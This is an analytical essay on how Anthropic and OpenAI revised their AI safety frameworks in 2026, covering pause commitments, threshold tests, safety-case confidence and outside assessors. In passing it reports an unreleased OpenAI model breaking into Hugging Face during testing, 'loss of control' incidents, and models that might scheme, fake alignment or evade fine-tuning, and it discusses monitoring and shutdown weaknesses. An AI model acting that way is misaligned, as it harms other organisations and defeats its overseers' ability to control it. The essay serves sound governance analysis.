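Anthropic and OpenAI both changed how they judge safety before they had much to compare the new judgements with. Anthropic published its first Risk Reports on 24 February 2026, together with the new policy that called for them. The same policy ended a rule that could have obliged the company to stop. In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework. Three months later, it was still rating models on the old scale while reviewing training runs with safety cases.

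Developers also adopted the first frameworks before they had the measurements those frameworks needed. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Scaling AI Safely* (2024) that companies needed better ways to evaluate risk before a framework could meaningfully bind them. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, called for tests with a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scaling. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict that far with any confidence and that in one area it had relied on rough predictions instead.

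### What Anthropic dropped and added

As GovAI describes, version 3.0 removed the wording that had implied a pause whenever safeguards fell short, along with several other obligations.

| Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| An implied duty to pause when safeguards fall short | Freedom to pause, but no duty |
| Protections set out for two levels beyond current models | Protections set out for the next level only |
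| An "affirmative case" once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation that all developers make a "strong argument" at a redefined threshold |
| Security against theft by governments at the higher levels | The same security, as a recommendation to the industry |

Anthropic never finished some of the standards it later dropped. In its first policy, it promised to define the protections for the fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. It put third-level protections in place in May 2025, but according to GovAI, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

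In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are better and cost about the same. It kept its existing protections.

Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with a passage on cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under assessment without setting a threshold for them. It didn't explain these removals. GovAI suspects that the company now thinks these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. An explanation would have been useful, since OpenAI was restricting work on Astra because of its hacking abilities less than six months later.

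Anthropic then revised the new policy three times by the end of May. The first revision, on 2 April, clarified the threshold for AI research, which was the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Readers had pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole advance twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic replied that it meant the first. Under the second reading, Claude Opus 4.6 would already have met the threshold on the day Anthropic published the policy, because the median estimate among its staff was that the model had doubled their productivity.

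Later in April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to reflect the threat more closely.

### The pressure not to declare a threshold crossed

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise if-then commitments in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), his personal account, gives the fullest explanation of why the company wanted the rewrite.

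The two highest thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research, would have required Anthropic to protect any model that crossed either against government-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought a model had a reasonable chance of crossing one within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could do the company extreme damage by declaring a threshold crossed, and he didn't think the public would gain much.

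Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He was defending a change he had led, so that assurance deserves less weight than his admission of the pressure, which doesn't reflect well on the company.

This pressure can affect decisions even if nobody lies. Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical model, has a rule requiring a two-year pause if the model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks. Kestrel solved 22 on a small computing budget and 44 on a larger one. Everyone involved knows which decisions would keep the company in business, and several of those are defensible. A manager can sincerely argue that the small budget is more realistic, score the doubtful runs as failures, or ask for one more month of testing.

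Karnofsky's second argument concerns what he calls the grey zone. When Anthropic activated its third-level protections in May 2025, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical misuse was low. More than nine months later, despite a great deal of work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

An uplift trial can leave a company in this position. Suppose a trial finds that Kestrel multiplies novices' chance of success by somewhere between 0.7 and 2.6, and the company's limit is a doubling. The company can't show that it is under the limit, so a strict rule would require it to stop. But it can't show any harmful effect either, since the range includes 1, so it has little evidence to persuade a rival or a government to stop as well. Karnofsky once imagined a single risk threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent harm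 but late enough to convince the world. He now thinks there is a wide gap between the point where stopping would prevent harm and the point where the world would be convinced, and that a company pausing alone in that gap would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

His argument is strongest against commitments nobody can meet. He thinks the old policy worked well where the target was hard but reachable. Anthropic made its models more resistant to jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons than it otherwise would have, because the policy made this a shared goal for many departments. Nothing similar happened with the fourth level. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon.

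### What the critics answer

The most obvious reply is that a company that can rewrite a commitment at any time has not committed itself to anything. Karnofsky answers that changing the policy took a year of effort, so Anthropic could hardly do it at will. But that effort was all internal, and people outside the company had treated the policy as a promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

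The first version of the old policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI concludes that the commitments had always been conditional, and that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought otherwise.

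METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, required a company using the exit clause to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. Critics can object that Anthropic never had to make that statement because it rewrote its policy instead. Karnofsky answers that in the grey zone the statement would have alarmed nobody, and other companies would have learned that they could scrap their commitments without consequences. He may be right about the public reaction, but regulators would still have had a dated admission they could use.

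Another objection is that Anthropic removed the wrong source of pressure on its staff. They felt pressure because the company both judged its own models and suffered the consequences of its judgements. Removing the consequences relieves the pressure, but so would having someone else judge the models. Anthropic has taken a small step towards this, but it commits to outside review only in narrow circumstances.

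Researchers at GovAI were rather negative about Anthropic's new policy at first, mainly because they thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a Risk Report admitting high risk may not attract the attention it would by breaking a promise to pause. The researchers became more positive after a closer look, mainly because they thought the Risk Reports and the roadmap would make the company more transparent. They also preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. Losing the pause worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever use it.

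Anthropic's decisions in November complicate both sides of this argument. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed pretraining by six weeks, though no rule required it to do either. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it decided on the postponement independently of any safety incident. The company could therefore still pause after giving up the duty to do so. But without a published condition to accompany the six-week period, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic achieved what it stopped for.

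### OpenAI announces a rewrite

On 18 August, after two separate events, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

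The attack exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework, which required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. A model with a lower rating could therefore do a lot of damage before release without the company breaking its own rules. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

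OpenAI had named some of the relevant dangers sixteen months earlier. Its April 2025 revision of the framework put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards into a new group of "research categories", which had no thresholds because OpenAI was still working out the threat models and tests. One of its conditions for a full category was that the risk be measurable. Although that condition is sensible for a framework built on test scores, it left OpenAI without a binding rule for risks it could describe but not yet measure.

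OpenAI said the rewrite was part of a wider tightening and not only a response to the attack, according to Free Press Journal. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* adds that the attack made the company realise its safety assumptions had been too weak. OpenAI began requiring closer monitoring of reinforcement learning on its most capable models before any new framework existed. Amelia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, said staff could not proceed with training runs until those runs met the new requirements.

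The day before the announcement, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

Three months later, OpenAI had still not published the rewritten framework. When it published its safety case guidelines in September, it was still working on a framework to codify them. Meanwhile, it used the old scale alongside the new procedure. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, and rated it Critical, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. It also began requiring an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

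### Sound reasons and convenient ones

Together, the two companies illustrate five reasons for changing a framework early. A developer can give any of these reasons in good faith or to hide its real one, so outsiders need a way to tell which.

| Reason | Evidence that it is sound | Evidence that it is convenient |
|---|---|---|
| The old tests no longer separate models | The developer replaces the tests and keeps the threshold | The threshold goes too |
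| The old rule rewards understating the risk | The developer reports worse findings once the penalty is gone | Its findings stay as favourable as before |
| An incident exposed a missing risk | The new rule would have caught the incident | The developer also drops unrelated rules |
| The obligations cost too much | The developer publishes its estimate well in advance | It discovers the cost when the obligation falls due |
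| The law has changed | The developer can point to a provision that conflicts with its old rule | It could have obeyed both |

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight companies and found that public tests of biological knowledge were common but soon became too easy. Anthropic had the same problem with its tests of AI research. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic had removed both the threshold and the affirmative case it would have triggered.

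Those dates look bad for Anthropic, but Karnofsky had been working on the change for a year, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 before its policy required one. Still, worn-out tests are a reason to replace the tests, not to raise the threshold. To justify a higher threshold, Anthropic needs its other arguments, about incentives and competitors.

If the argument about incentives is right, and staff at Anthropic were under pressure to play down what their models could do, some of the company's findings should become less flattering now that a bad finding no longer stops development. Readers can look for this change in successive Risk Reports. Some pressure will remain, since customers, investors and regulators also read the reports.

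OpenAI's use of the Hugging Face attack to justify changing its framework passes the test in the table fairly well. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and it now monitors such models. The change also made its work slower and more expensive, so convenience is an unlikely motive. This judgement is provisional because the company could still relax other parts of the framework when it publishes the rewrite.

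The evidence on Anthropic is most mixed when it comes to cost. Karnofsky cites RAND, an American research organisation, which considers the highest level of security for model weights currently impossible to achieve. That supports dropping a promise to reach it unilaterally. An earlier change looks more convenient for the company. In May 2025, the month it activated its third-level protections, Anthropic amended a footnote so that they no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Even so, Anthropic narrowed the obligation just as it came due, and readers of the policy could not have known beforehand that it would.

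A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that don't. Since 2025, OpenAI has had a clause that, as quoted by AiNews, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An outsider can test a company's claim that this has happened by asking which competitor it means and what that competitor failed to do. Anthropic has to discuss its competitors' safeguards in a Risk Report if it goes ahead with a high-risk model, but Karnofsky admits that companies know little about one another's precautions.

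The law explains less of these changes than one might expect, because both companies wrote separate documents to meet their legal duties and neither had to alter its main policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such document, and OpenAI says it will update it as the requirements change. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control". The lawsuit could well influence the rewrite, but it came too late to explain the decision of 18 August.

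### One score on a new test

A developer loses information when it changes frameworks, even if it has a good reason to change. Suppose a company has a test of 100 tasks on which experts average 85 per cent, and its policy requires extra safeguards for any model that reaches that score. Its models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 score 40, 70 and 92 per cent.

The company reasonably decides that the test has become too easy. The share of tasks that the models failed went from 60 to 30 to 8 per cent, so failures first halved and then fell by almost three-quarters, yet the gain in score shrank from 30 points to 22. The next model can gain at most 8 points. The company therefore writes a harder test and runs it only on the 2026 model, which scores 35 per cent.

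We can learn almost nothing about progress or danger from this number alone, because no expert has taken the new test and no other model has a score on it. The company still needs a threshold, so it chooses 50 per cent for the time being. The model hasn't changed, but it was well above the old threshold and is now well below the new one, so the company no longer has to apply the extra safeguards.

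Now suppose the company runs the two older models on the new test. The results could take very different forms.

| Model | Old test | New test, steady progress | New test, sudden jump | New test, little progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 6% | 2% | 31% |
| 2025 | 70% | 18% | 5% | 33% |
| 2026 | 92% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

With steady progress, the company can carry on much as before. After a sudden jump, it should find out what the 2026 model has learned to do and test the next one sooner. The result in the last column would be hard to interpret, because the new test may measure a skill that the company's training hardly affects, or most of its tasks may be faulty.

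The company can also use the older scores to translate its threshold. On the old test, 85 lies 15 points above the 2025 model's score, out of the 22 points between that model and its successor. If progress was steady, the same fraction of the way from 18 to 35 on the new test is

18 + (15/22) × (35 − 18) ≈ 30.

So the old threshold corresponds to about 30 per cent on the new test, and the provisional choice of 50 was much too lenient. The 2026 model scored 35 per cent, so it still needs the safeguards. The figure of 30 is rough, but much better than an arbitrary one. Drawing the line on a scale of odds instead of percentages gives about 27, and with only 100 tasks the model's score is uncertain by about nine points either way.

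The translation fails if the two tests measure different things. In the last column, the same calculation gives 34 per cent, but a one-point difference there separates a model below expert level from one above it, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. The company would then need experts to take the new test. It should ask them to do so anyway, because the policy's claim was about experts and reruns only compare the models with one another.

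### What reruns can restore

METR faced this problem in practice when it moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in 2026. It changed its tasks and its testing software together, so either change might have raised a new model's score. The software alone made o3's time horizon about 20 per cent longer in one system than in the other. If METR had tested o3 only in the less favourable system and an equally capable successor only in the other, the successor would have seemed that much better.

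METR also recalculated the horizons of older models with the new tasks, which let it draw the trend on one scale and compare models with each other again. This did not improve the comparison with people, because most of the longest tasks still had only estimated human times.

OpenAI took similar care with perplexity, giving scores on its current test data for models as old as GPT-3.5, so the measure had a baseline from the start. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no such figures from other laboratories, and the only known exception is a single score from Microsoft. An industry-wide limit would therefore begin with almost no baseline outside OpenAI.

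Reruns require the developer to have kept the old models and to give them the same tools and computing budget as the new one. A very old model may also fail every task. Pachocki remarks that it would make little sense to run GPT-2 or GPT-3 on most modern benchmarks. If the 2024 model in the example had solved none of the 100 new tasks, the company would know only that its true success rate was probably below 3 per cent. The company can avoid this by including some of the harder tasks from the old test in the new one, which gives weaker models something to solve and links the two scales.

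After changing its framework, a developer can rerun evaluations to restore a trend line, but trust is harder to restore. GovAI reports that some people who had relied on Anthropic's pause commitment now doubt its newer promises. It also worries that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken theirs without adding the new reports. A developer that breaks a commitment can still publish what the old rule would have required, so that people can judge what they lost.

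### Switching, waiting or running both

A developer that switches frameworks at once no longer has to work under the old rule's flaws. Karnofsky considered the change urgent because he thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's safety work every day. He also feared that changing the rule only when a company was about to reach a threshold would send a much worse signal. That concern is a good argument for changing early, but it supports announcing the change early as much as ending the old rule early.

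Whether a developer can reasonably change frameworks without a baseline depends on whether the change adds safeguards or relaxes them. OpenAI didn't need to know the normal rate of escapes before it extended its monitoring, because unnecessary monitoring would only waste some computing power. A developer that relaxes a rule is relying on the claim that the model is safe enough without it, and supporting that claim usually requires a baseline.

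Waiting for the baseline, on the other hand, may take too long. A trial with hundreds of novices takes many months, and OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in hacking in about seven months. The baseline could easily arrive after the model it was meant for. Meanwhile, the company would keep making decisions by a rule it no longer believes in. Waiting makes more sense if the company also pauses the work in question, as OpenAI did with parts of its training in August. The delay then sets back the company instead of leaving the public at risk.

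The remaining choice is to run both frameworks for a while, but Karnofsky objects that a company can't follow two plans. Its security staff need to know whether to work towards the roadmap's achievable goals or the old policy's ideal ones, and a company that told them to ignore the old policy would gain little by keeping it. He also expects the old thresholds to distort the new Risk Reports, since staff would constantly have to argue that no model had crossed one.

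Both objections are to keeping the old obligations, and they apply only weakly to keeping the old measurements. Anthropic could state in each Risk Report whether its models would have crossed the previous policy's thresholds, and what that policy would have required, without promising to meet those requirements. Staff would have less reason to distort the answer, because it would no longer stop the company from training models. Some pressure to distort it would remain, because the answer might still embarrass Anthropic.

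OpenAI's experience suggests that keeping an old scale while working on a new framework is practical. Because OpenAI did this, it could report that the risk rating had risen from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber to Critical for GPT-6 Cyber. If it had switched to safety cases alone, readers would have had an argument about a single model and no simple way to see that the risk had grown.

A developer that runs both the old and new frameworks needs to decide in advance what happens when they disagree. The safest rule is to apply the stricter verdict whenever the developer can provide the safeguards it requires. If the old framework requires something impossible, the developer can report the conflict and explain why it is going ahead. It also has to run two sets of tests, though the old set takes little extra work because the tasks and software already exist. The old verdict stops being useful once every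 new model scores far above the old threshold. By then, the developer should have scores on both scales for several models, and results from a group of people who have taken the new test.

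## How much confidence a safety case earns, and who checks it

The safety case for selling access to Kestrel, the hypothetical model, had four sub-claims: that Kestrel cannot give a novice meaningful help with a pathogen, that the test questions cover the steps at which novices fail, that the testers brought out nearly all of Kestrel's ability, and that no likely improvement within the year would change any of this. Suppose the company has since repaired the weak ones, and a reviewer is now 95 per cent confident in each of the four. All four must be true for the case to hold, and if they are independent, the chance of that is 0.95^4, or about 81 per cent.

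The four claims probably aren't independent. If the testers did a poor job of elicitation, Kestrel is also more likely to be able to help novices, so those two claims would tend to be false together. Each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can't be more than 20 per cent, however the claims depend on each other. The reviewer's confidence in all four is therefore at least 80 per cent, compared with 81 per cent if they were independent. Both figures assume that the four claims together are enough to establish the top claim. If she is 95 per cent sure of that too, the minimum falls to 75 per cent and the figure for independent claims to 77 per cent.

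Most safety cases have far more than four parts.

| Claims that must all be true | Confidence in all of them, at 95% each, if independent | Floor, whatever their dependence | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 80% | 98.7% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 0 | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0 | 99.9% |

### A small piece of a real template

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Its users first build an argument in which every step is logically valid, then look for reasons it might fail, and then decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain. They assign probabilities only after completing these steps.

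The chosen part of the safety case concerns new kinds of cyberattack. The developer claims that it could detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this, covering monitoring, revising the safety case and the emergency shutdown. Each sub-claim needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence represents real conditions. A further side-claim is that the three steps follow one another without delay. To have 95 per cent confidence in the whole, the developer needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of these seven elements.

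Overall confidence falls sharply when the individual values are lower. Barrett and colleagues made up seven values for illustration, including 60 per cent for the evidence on monitoring. Multiplying them gave about 20 per cent, and the lower bound was zero. They say both methods assume independence, but the lower bound doesn't need that assumption.

Doubt about the argument matters most when the claim is about a tiny risk. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in an argument that a model meets Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million per year, and thinks the yearly risk could be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. Her overall estimate is then about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so lowering the claimed figure would barely change her estimate.

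### Raising the figure

A developer can raise confidence in a safety claim by collecting evidence of a different kind. Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent confident that Kestrel can't help novices, and the company runs a second, similar set of written questions. Kestrel would probably score low on these whether or not the claim is true, say 95 per cent of the time if it is true and 90 per cent if it is false. Another low score therefore raises her confidence only to 81 per cent. A laboratory trial with novices is more likely to expose a false claim. If the trial would look reassuring 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 30 per cent when it is false, a reassuring result raises her confidence from 80 to 92 per cent.

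The company can also build a second argument that would be enough by itself, for example that its safeguards would stop novices even if Kestrel could help them. If the two arguments are independent and the reviewer is 80 per cent confident in each, she can be 96 per cent confident that at least one holds. The gain is smaller if both arguments could fail for the same reason, such as the company underestimating how persistent novices are. Barrett and colleagues leave structures like this to future research.

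The underlying figures usually come from experts' judgement, and safety engineers have little faith in them. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. Barrett's team tried replacing the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The copies estimated a probability, saw a summary of one another's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the method was better calibrated than Metaculus, a forecasting site.

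They then applied it to eight reasons why the cyber template might fail. The copies gave seven of them a probability between 62 and 73 per cent, and gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Repeating the exercise gave similar answers, so other people can reproduce the figures. But copies of one model have the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. The 19 per cent figure can't be applied to the models of 2026, which are much better at recognising tests.

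Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using such numbers to compare versions of an argument, and Barrett and colleagues agree. A company could use them to judge whether a laboratory trial or a better red team would strengthen its case more, but it shouldn't use them to tell its board that the case is, say, 93 per cent certain.

### Looking for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater, or reason to doubt a claim despite the evidence, which call for different repairs:

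- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For example, a novice has already used Kestrel to rescue a failed experiment.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when the answer key for 30 of the 240 questions turns out to be wrong.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the two. Kestrel's score may be accurate, but the questions test written advice and novices fail because of clumsy hands.

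Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. The developer has to refute the defeater or change the system or the argument. It can also record a minor doubt as residual, but then someone has to assess the risk and explicitly accept it.

This last option can be circular. The cyber template relies on monitoring to deal with new kinds of attack, so if the monitoring is doubtful, the developer has to assess the risk from attacks it can't describe. Barrett and colleagues found no solution to this, though they suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning how well people could withstand an attack and recover.

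One proposal is for developers to search in rounds for defeaters, which are reasons the safety case might be wrong. The team that wrote the case first imagines that the case has failed and asks why. Colleagues from outside the team then attack it, and reviewers from outside the company do the same. The team repairs the case after each round. Outsiders can find serious faults that insiders miss, as when external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch by accident.

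A team with many defeaters must also decide which to resolve first. Barrett and colleagues propose a score that adds a defeater's probability to its effect on confidence in the top claim, then divides the sum by the effort needed to resolve it. In their example, past attacks that went unnoticed for weeks score (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. Evidence that managers under pressure ignore the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team addresses the attacks first.

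Adding a defeater's probability to its effect is questionable. If both took the same effort, a defeater with a probability of 0.9 and an effect of 0.01 would outrank one with a probability of 0.3 and an effect of 0.5, even though the second is far more damaging. Multiplying the two numbers would reverse the order. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the weights given to each factor matter and advise teams to test how much the weights change the ranking.

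### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to interpret doubtful evidence as a sign of safety.

The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people responsible for it had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. In the official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that they had assumed from the start that an aircraft type with decades of service was safe, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

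The Nimrod Review favoured replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which set out the dangers. Clymer and colleagues later proposed having reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. AI developers therefore have no example of an industry where the combination has worked, though this history doesn't show that using both would fail.

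Barrett and colleagues accept that developers who write their own safety cases engage in motivated reasoning. They would appoint opponents with the opposite motive, as a court hears both a defence lawyer and a prosecutor. OpenAI's dissenting report on each training run is a version of this. But a prosecutor can demand documents and question witnesses, and doesn't work for the defendant. An opponent who has five days with selected documents can't balance an author who has spent months with the model. The strength of this reply to Leveson therefore depends on the opponent's access and independence.

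Confirmation bias can affect threshold frameworks too, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to safety cases. Karnofsky described heavy pressure at Anthropic to conclude that models had not crossed the old thresholds. A safety case at least gives critics a written argument with specific steps to challenge.

### What safety engineers miss in AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the practice. Researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their record in other industries, but this justification fails if they leave out the methods behind that record.

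Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI developers start their safety cases too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. In most AI safety cases, developers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests found nothing alarming. An aircraft is safe because its engineers reduced hazards at every stage of design, and test flights only add to the evidence from that work. Feakins and colleagues also dislike proposals to write separate cases for different stages of training, since a decision made in one stage may create a hazard in another. They also think a company's safety culture matters more as its models become more capable.

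They also found a gap in the cyber template, which gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Barrett and colleagues' seven elements are part of an attempt to fill that gap, and they show how much doubt was hidden in that single step.

Feakins and colleagues present a case study in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links goals to the arguments and evidence for them. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case study covers two hazardous events, one involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the other involving deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each event, they examine the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

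In the case of weapons capabilities, a model learns about dangerous topics from its pretraining data, which is too large for the developer to clean completely. The developer can train the model on human preferences so that it refuses harmful requests, but this works imperfectly, so the developer also trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The developer records the decision.

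The case study shows how to organise such an argument, but it isn't a safety case for a real system. Its evidence comes from published research by different groups, so there is no single model that a reviewer could approve or reject. Its top goal covers all catastrophic impacts, but it addresses only two hazards, so it would also need an argument that no others matter. Feakins and colleagues present the case study as a foundation for later work.

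They also suggest borrowing the British principle that a company should keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. They acknowledge that the harm from an existential catastrophe might count as infinite, but think the principle eases this difficulty. It's hard to see how, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

Defenders of the AI work can reply that most of it consists of early sketches that openly leave things out. Practice has also moved towards what Feakins and colleagues want. OpenAI's September guidelines ask for a safety case before a training run continues, and they cover the training data and graders as well as the finished model. Feakins and colleagues also concede that many quantitative methods from older industries may not work for AI. Their criticism about timing is still sound, particularly after an unreleased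 OpenAI model broke into another company.

### Whether developers will have time

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if AI progress is fast. A high-assurance safety case gives very strong grounds for believing that the risk of catastrophe is very low. To produce one, companies would need scientific understanding they don't have, and a company in a close race is unlikely to wait for it.

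Events since then mostly support him. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in hacking in about seven months, and the company calls full safety cases an aspiration. Barrett and colleagues' calculation also supports him, since nobody knows how to reach 99.3 per cent confidence in claims about monitoring or staff behaviour.

One reply is that a safety case can be useful long before it provides high assurance. Decision-makers can see which claims are weak, and a company that can't make its case learns that it doesn't know whether to proceed. Greenblatt's objection would then count against relying on a case to approve a launch, but much less against writing one.

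Another reply is that governments or the companies together could slow the race, but this depends on rules that don't exist yet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

In another post, which Feakins and colleagues discuss, Greenblatt suggests that developers publish risk reports instead of safety cases, which he thinks have bad effects on how people reason. He would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. The disagreement is partly about words, but the author of a risk report may conclude that the risk is high, and so is under less pressure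 than the author of a safety case, which fails unless it shows that the system is safe. Anthropic's Risk Reports have this advantage in principle.

### Who inside the company can refuse

A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw in a safety case has no effect unless someone can reject the case. At OpenAI, several senior managers can each veto a training run, so one sceptic among them is enough to stop it. This is a good rule when the main danger is groupthink, but all of the managers work for the company that wants to train the model.

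Board members are further from the work and depend on what staff tell them. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a case to people without technical training with a diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the level of agreement among experts and the confidence in the conclusion. Readers can then see when confidence is low, even if the argument looks tidy. They also advise stating the chance that something will go wrong, because people take more risks when they hear "90 per cent safe" than when they hear "a 10 per cent chance of harm".

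The reviewer should also sign a statement. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one in which she declares that she has actively explored doubts and identified what evidence would disprove the case. A board member could usefully ask to see what she identified.

### The four outside assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro reports that the company also linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz describes the terms.

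| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Covers one run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | May not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
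| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo has the most detailed terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can also report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

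Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages.

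These terms fall well short of an employee's access, as three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said publicly. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had led the 2024 work on safety cases for scheming. He said that in the week he left, auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, and nobody could tell him why, given Altman's promise. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three over information shared in an outside safety collaboration, and the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking freely to assessors.

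OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, but Altman had made his promise without such qualifications.

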